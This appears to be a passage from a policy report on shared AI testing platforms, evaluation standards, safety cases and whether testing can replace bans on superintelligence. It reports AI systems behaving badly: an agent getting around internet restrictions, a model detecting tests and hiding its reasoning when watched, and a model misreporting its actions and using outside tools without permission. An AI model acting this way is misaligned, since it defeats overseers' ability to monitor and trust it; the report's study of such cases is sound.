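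Governments could misuse a national site too. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on AI research could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. An official who decides which models to test first, and for how long, would have some of that power. Published deadlines and a right of appeal would limit it, but deadlines also pressure testers to approve systems they don't yet understand.

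Smaller platforms show how organisations can share a site without seeing each other's work. On the Finnish platform described by Abrahamsson, every request passes through a central layer that checks who is asking and what they may do. Experiments run elsewhere, so a heavy or faulty one can't interfere with the checks. The platform approves low-risk roles automatically and sends sensitive ones to a person. It is still a prototype for industrial trials, so it provides little evidence that this separation would hold against an agent skilled at hacking.

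### What a regulatory sandbox provides

Under the EU's AI Act, member states must provide regulatory sandboxes. A firm that joins one agrees a plan with the authorities, then develops or tests its AI system for a limited time under their supervision. The authorities advise the firm on the law and won't fine it for breaking the Act during the trial if it follows the plan and their advice in good faith. At the end, the firm can get written proof of what it did, which may help it show that its product complies.

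A firm in a regulatory sandbox remains liable for any harm it causes to others, and the authorities don't have to provide isolated computers, a standard set of dangerous-capability tests or a judgement that the system is safe. The sandbox is therefore most useful to a firm that is unsure how the law applies to its product, such as a tool for sorting job applications. A developer that doesn't know whether its model will attack outside computers needs a technical sandbox first, though the records from it could become evidence in the regulatory sandbox.

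### What sharing could add

The most obvious gain from sharing a platform is that test results would be easier to compare. Developers usually use different tasks, tools and scoring to measure how often their agents misbehave, so a buyer or regulator can't tell whether a 2% rate at one company is better than a 5% rate at another. A shared platform could hold those conditions fixed, as Perplexity and Nvidia did on a small scale when they tried nine models against one sandbox.

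Sharing also lets people check each other's work. In the joint exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's scoring of the English tasks, and France tried different instructions for the judges. A single institute could have hired second scorers, but they would probably have shared its scoring habits.

Sharing can also pay for work that no participant would do alone. Few institutes employ fluent speakers of Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili who can also judge an AI agent's conduct. The participants divided the languages among themselves, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Sharing costs would matter even more for a large simulated economy, because building a convincing world costs much more than adding another model to it.

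The strongest argument for sharing a platform may be that some tests need models from rival developers. Emergence AI could build its mixed-model town because anyone can pay to use released models. Testing how an unreleased OpenAI agent behaves among unreleased Anthropic and Google agents would require access to all three at once. The companies might refuse, partly because a developer can train its own model on what a rival's model writes. A neutral host could keep the transcripts and give each company only the parts about its own agents, but then a company might not be able to tell what had provoked its agent.

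### What sharing could expose

A central site would be an attractive target for thieves. If five developers sent it their weights, a thief could get all five models by breaking into one place. The developers would also keep their own copies, so the site would be one more place to steal from.

Developers could avoid this by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting the site send requests over a secure connection. But a developer that runs the model can read the test questions in those requests, and could then train later models on them, deliberately or accidentally. So either the developer has to trust the site with the weights, or the site has to trust the developer with the questions.

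Secure enclaves might reduce the need for trust. These are protected areas of a computer that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read, so a model could be tested on secret questions inside one. Charnock and colleagues caution that such methods probably have to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for very large models, and note that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once.

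A single fault in a shared platform can also affect everyone's results. The instructions for one InterCode puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four failures in one set of ten attempts. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test machines couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. Seah and colleagues warn that such faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. In a test for dangerous skills, underestimating a model is the harmful kind of error, because it makes releasing the model look safer.

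Some simple arithmetic shows what sharing changes. Suppose five developers each build a test environment, and each environment has an independent 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. Compare that with one shared environment, which might be no better built or might benefit from the pooled money and attention:

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one developer's test is faulty | Chance that all five are faulty | Average number of faulty tests |
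|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate environments, 10% risk each | 41% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| One shared environment, 10% risk | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| One shared environment, 2% risk | 2% | 2% | 0.1 |

If the shared environment is no better than the others, sharing doesn't change the average number of faulty tests, but it makes the faults occur together. The harm is greater than the table suggests, because separate tests can expose each other's errors. If four developers find that their models can break into a simulated bank and the fifth finds nothing, the fifth has a reason to check its equipment. If all five use the same faulty environment, their results will agree and they will probably feel reassured.

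But if sharing reduces the risk of a fault to 2%, there are far fewer faulty tests on average. The case for a shared platform therefore depends largely on whether the extra users make faults less likely. Each could notice a mistake such as a wrong file name, but might also assume that somebody else has already checked.

Anthropic's incidents are a warning about the second possibility. One outside partner had built all the tests involved, and its mistake went unnoticed for months. If the partner had supplied the same environment to other developers, their models would have had the same connection.

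Separate platforms do not guarantee independence, either. Open internet access was common in hacking tests, so testers using separate computers could have made the same bad decision as AISI. Habits spread through published methods, shared training and people who change jobs.

A reasonable compromise would be to share the routine tests but keep a second platform, built by different people, for decisions that would be hard to reverse. If each platform had an independent 2% chance of a serious fault, the chance that both were faulty would be 0.04%. The real figure would be higher, because the two teams would have read the same papers and could make the same mistakes. The teams could lower it by using different software and contractors, and by not seeing each other's results until both had finished.

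### Common standards

Organisations can also share standards but build their own environments, which avoids putting every model in one place. In November 2026 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI models and agents. It is mainly for the senior people who authorise these tests, and it focuses on the riskier tests, where agents can run code or use networks, or where testers have switched off a model's safeguards.

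The guidance advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools and access, to give it as few permissions as possible, and to use passwords and keys that expire quickly. It also advises operators to practise stopping a test in an emergency and to use past incidents to improve later tests. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. AISI reached the same conclusion after its July incident.

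*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is much broader in scope. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. The main document sets research priorities, including secure infrastructure for evaluations. A companion document gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under these principles, an agent should have only the access it needs, people should be able to trace its actions to it and interrupt it, and it should be tested against deliberate attack before it is used.

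The range of contributors is encouraging, because American and Chinese companies are unlikely to put their best models on the same computers. Casper and Mindermann argue that competitors often have a common interest in research on managing risk, at least where it doesn't reveal sensitive commercial knowledge. A method for recording what an agent did is easy to share on those terms. Techniques for making a model reveal a hidden ability are harder to share, since they may help a competitor or an attacker as much as a tester.

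It is also easier to agree on principles this general. "Human oversight" could mean a person who approves every command or one who reads a summary the next morning. Some principles are also less developed than others, and those about groups of agents still depend on unfinished research. The provisions on access are more detailed. The EU code gives a number of days, and a standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. But AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access", and parties can easily disagree about what is sufficient.

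Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Outsiders could quite easily check whether some of the Australian advice is being followed. An inspector can ask the operators, without warning, to stop a test, then time how long they take. It is harder to check that an agent has no more access than it needs, because the inspector has to understand the task as well as its designers do.

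## Can testing take the place of limits on building superintelligence?

A test can't stop anyone from building a superintelligence unless somebody has agreed beforehand to act on the result. Several AI developers had published policies for acting on test results by 2024, and in 2026 OpenAI began to require a written safety argument before some training runs. But each company can change its own rules. A ban or a cap on computing power doesn't depend on how a system behaves, so a deceptive system couldn't get round it by behaving well in a test. But people would still need evidence to decide when to lift a ban, and much of it would have to come from tests.

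### From a ban to voluntary checks

The strictest proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban that would be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep control (Future of Life Institute, *prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Its signatories include Bengio and Hinton. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo.

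In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. No government has yet enacted such a ban. Supporters of a ban, including the campaign group ControlAI, argue that even a limited experiment with a superintelligence could do irreversible harm.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has worked out what a ban would require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt research towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. Because the two countries don't trust each other, inspectors would have to verify that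 both had stopped. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's technical lead, and that governments aren't yet willing to sign it.

Supporters of pacing want AI to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The best known, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of agents might do if it were more capable and no better behaved. Christiano drew a similar lesson from the attack. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable",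 partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, which is a smaller request than a slowdown itself. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified level of ability.

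President Trump opposes a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Trump has supported voluntary checks. In September 2026, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

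TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body that the industry would fund and independent experts would mostly run. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market.

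### Testing a system that nobody has built

A system has to exist before anyone can test it. If merely creating a superintelligence is dangerous, even a perfect test of the finished system comes too late.

The best reply is that each system can be tested, and the result used to decide whether its developer may build the next. This requires a way to recognise which system would be the next step before anyone builds it, and the rival camps have proposed different measures.

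Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that limits AI training by computing power, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would forbid another run of that size, which developers had already exceeded by 2025.

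Developers would also have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. Someone hiding a group of that size could therefore break the monitoring rule quite easily, but not the prohibition.

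Inspectors can check a training run's computing power before it begins, and a model can't influence that figure by behaving well. But a compute limit weakens as algorithms improve, because 10^24 FLOP will train a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into algorithms. Such a restriction is much harder to verify, because researchers can develop new ideas without a data centre.

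OpenAI prefers to measure the model itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The main measure would be perplexity, used alongside other tests. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

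perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each of them 20% has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can track it during training, and it is hard to improve without modeling the text better.

But perplexity can miss changes in what a model can do. When new software around GPT-4 Turbo raised its success at exploiting flaws from 5% to 71%, its perplexity stayed the same. Further training on long tasks could also make a model a better agent without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. This is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests as well.

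Either measure would let people stop before building the next system. But people couldn't use either one to predict how much more dangerous that system would be, so each system has to be only a small step beyond the last. The case for a ban is strongest if developers can't keep the steps small, for instance because AI systems have taken over the research and one run leads to a much larger jump than anyone intended.

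### When a passed test does harm

A dangerous system might also pass its tests, and that might encourage people to go faster. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises this objection to a popular form of pacing in which a company has to persuade outside auditors that its model is safe before deploying it. If the auditors aren't persuaded, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

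Engineers call the company's argument a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They trace safety cases to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers use safety cases for decisions about development as well as deployment.

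Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to judge confusing and disputed arguments under great pressure to let the work continue. He expects that companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

Even a fairly good test could do harm in this way. Suppose ten of every 100 new systems are dangerous. With no test available, nervous developers release only 40 of the 100, without knowing which are dangerous, so on average they release four dangerous ones. If they then get a test that catches half of the dangerous systems, and release everything that passes, they release five dangerous ones. The test would have to catch more than 60% of the dangerous systems to leave people safer than they were without it.

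The best reply to Westover's objection is that developers aren't that nervous. If they would release 95 of the 100 without testing, the same test cuts dangerous releases from about nine or ten to five. So the objection is strong if testing would replace a ban or real hesitation, but weak if it would replace what most companies were doing in 2025.

Lifland, who also writes for Westover's organisation, the AI Futures Project, gives a similar reply on government powers. Amodei wants governments to be able to stop companies from releasing a model, and from training it or using it internally. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects bitter disputes over such decisions because the science of risk assessment is poor. He still supports giving governments this power, because otherwise companies would judge the risks of their own products.

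Westover also argues that checks on deployment come too late. Thieves could steal a company's discoveries before it deploys anything, and a company that waits until the last moment to stop may not be able to stop fast enough. OpenAI has partly accepted this point. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the industry's older safety policies focused too much on finished models. He says OpenAI now writes a safety case before any run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable.

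### What would lift a ban?

Researchers need evidence to reach the "broad scientific consensus" on safety that would end a ban. If they are not allowed to build anything close to a superintelligence, it is hard to see where they would get that evidence, and the ban might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on LessWrong, argues that even a short pause might have this result. On this view, AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and they might not return after a pause. The post calls never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The economic part of this argument is speculative, but anyone who thinks superintelligence would cure most diseases has to count a permanent ban as a large cost.

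Supporters of a ban can answer that people sometimes establish that something is safe before building it. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, physicists understood the theory well enough to calculate, without a trial explosion, that it would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

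A ban would give researchers time to look for that understanding, and they would need to test their ideas on real systems. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing models in use, so researchers could, for example, train one to conceal a harmless goal and see whether a new method can find it. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight, and they would remain so under a ban. A ban on new systems would make tests of existing ones more important, so testing and banning are less opposed than they seem in the public debate.

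The statement doesn't define "consensus", though. Its supporters could make the condition fairer by naming milestones now, such as independent teams finding the hidden goal in nearly every model they examine, over several generations of models. Even if those milestones were met, researchers would still have to extrapolate somewhat from weaker systems to a superintelligence. If no amount of evidence from weaker systems could justify that step, supporters of the ban should say they want it to be permanent.

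### Fixing the threshold first

Whether a test limits anything depends largely on what people decide before they see the result. Suppose a developer will release an agent only if it lies in less than 1% of runs, and it lies in two of 300. The observed rate of 0.67% is below the limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 2%, so the true rate could easily be twice the limit. A developer that hadn't decided beforehand which number to use could choose the one that allowed release. At the same observed rate, it would take about 2,600 runs to bring the upper bound below 1%.

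The limit also needs to be justified. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticised AI companies for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. She also wanted a way to hold them accountable if they wrongly classified a dangerous model as safe.

A company can also change a threshold when keeping it becomes a competitive disadvantage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies it compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt under such conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether a bad test result stops Anthropic could therefore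 depend on how far ahead it is at the time.

OpenAI's 2025 policy has a similar exception, which allows it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. The companies have a serious argument for these exceptions, because a careful developer that stops alone may be overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But the risk of being overtaken is an argument for a common rule, and it makes one company's promise to obey its own tests a weak substitute for a limit.

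### Who can stop a training run?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

Several senior people would review each document, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

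Giving several people a veto makes a stop more likely. If three reviewers each independently recognise a bad safety case half the time, at least one will object to it 88% of the time. If each also wrongly rejects one good case in ten, together they will block 27% of the good ones. But these reviewers wouldn't be independent. They read the same document, work for the same company and know what a delay costs, so they are likely to miss the same faults.

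Outside evaluators could help, but only if they can do more than write a report. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory tests and audits but doubts that they would have any enforcement power. He also says that the evaluators now working inside AI companies haven't received the full access they were promised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes internal oversight, in which a model has to pass a safety review before each new stage and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision. That committee is further from the research than the managers, but it is still part of the same organisation.

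### When the result is unclear

The most useful rule OpenAI adopted in 2026 may be the one for handling security alerts that staff can't quickly disprove. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitors raise an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activities it covers.

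This reverses the burden of proof. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert about agents messaging each other. The August rule would have required them to pause it, but only if they had classified the messages as a likely breach, and people can get that judgement wrong.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied such a strict rule to the release of GPT-6 Astra. According to 80,000 Hours, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If that account is right, OpenAI treated an unclear result as good enough. OpenAI now says that the first capability threshold should depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model, and the testers found that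 Astra fell short on this.

The company was stricter with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September it cancelled the planned release after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. She also said it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

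This is good evidence that a test can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that a test can stop development, since OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, and AISI was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra by December. The decision was also fairly easy. Altman described it as normal business, because customers wouldn't have liked the model. It would have been harder to hold back a model that customers loved but safety staff distrusted.

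OpenAI gave up more when it paused training. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Both pauses followed incidents, so they show that OpenAI will sometimes stop when something has gone wrong. They are weaker evidence of whether it would stop because a safety case was unconvincing.

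### Waiting without a test

A developer can also slow down without waiting for a bad result. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no incident prompted the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

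Because these delays apply to every such model, a model can't shorten them by recognising a test. For the same reason, they hold back safe models as long as dangerous ones. Lifland used a computer model of AI progress to estimate what they would achieve:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model's initial training | 2–3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
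| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longest wait are very uncertain, and he suspects the first row is slightly too low. The six-week delay has so little effect in his model because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

A waiting period is also more useful if testers work during it. A 14-day wait includes about ten working days, half of what the EU's code of practice calls for in most outside evaluations. A 60-day wait would give testers time to finish an evaluation, find a fault in the test and run it again.
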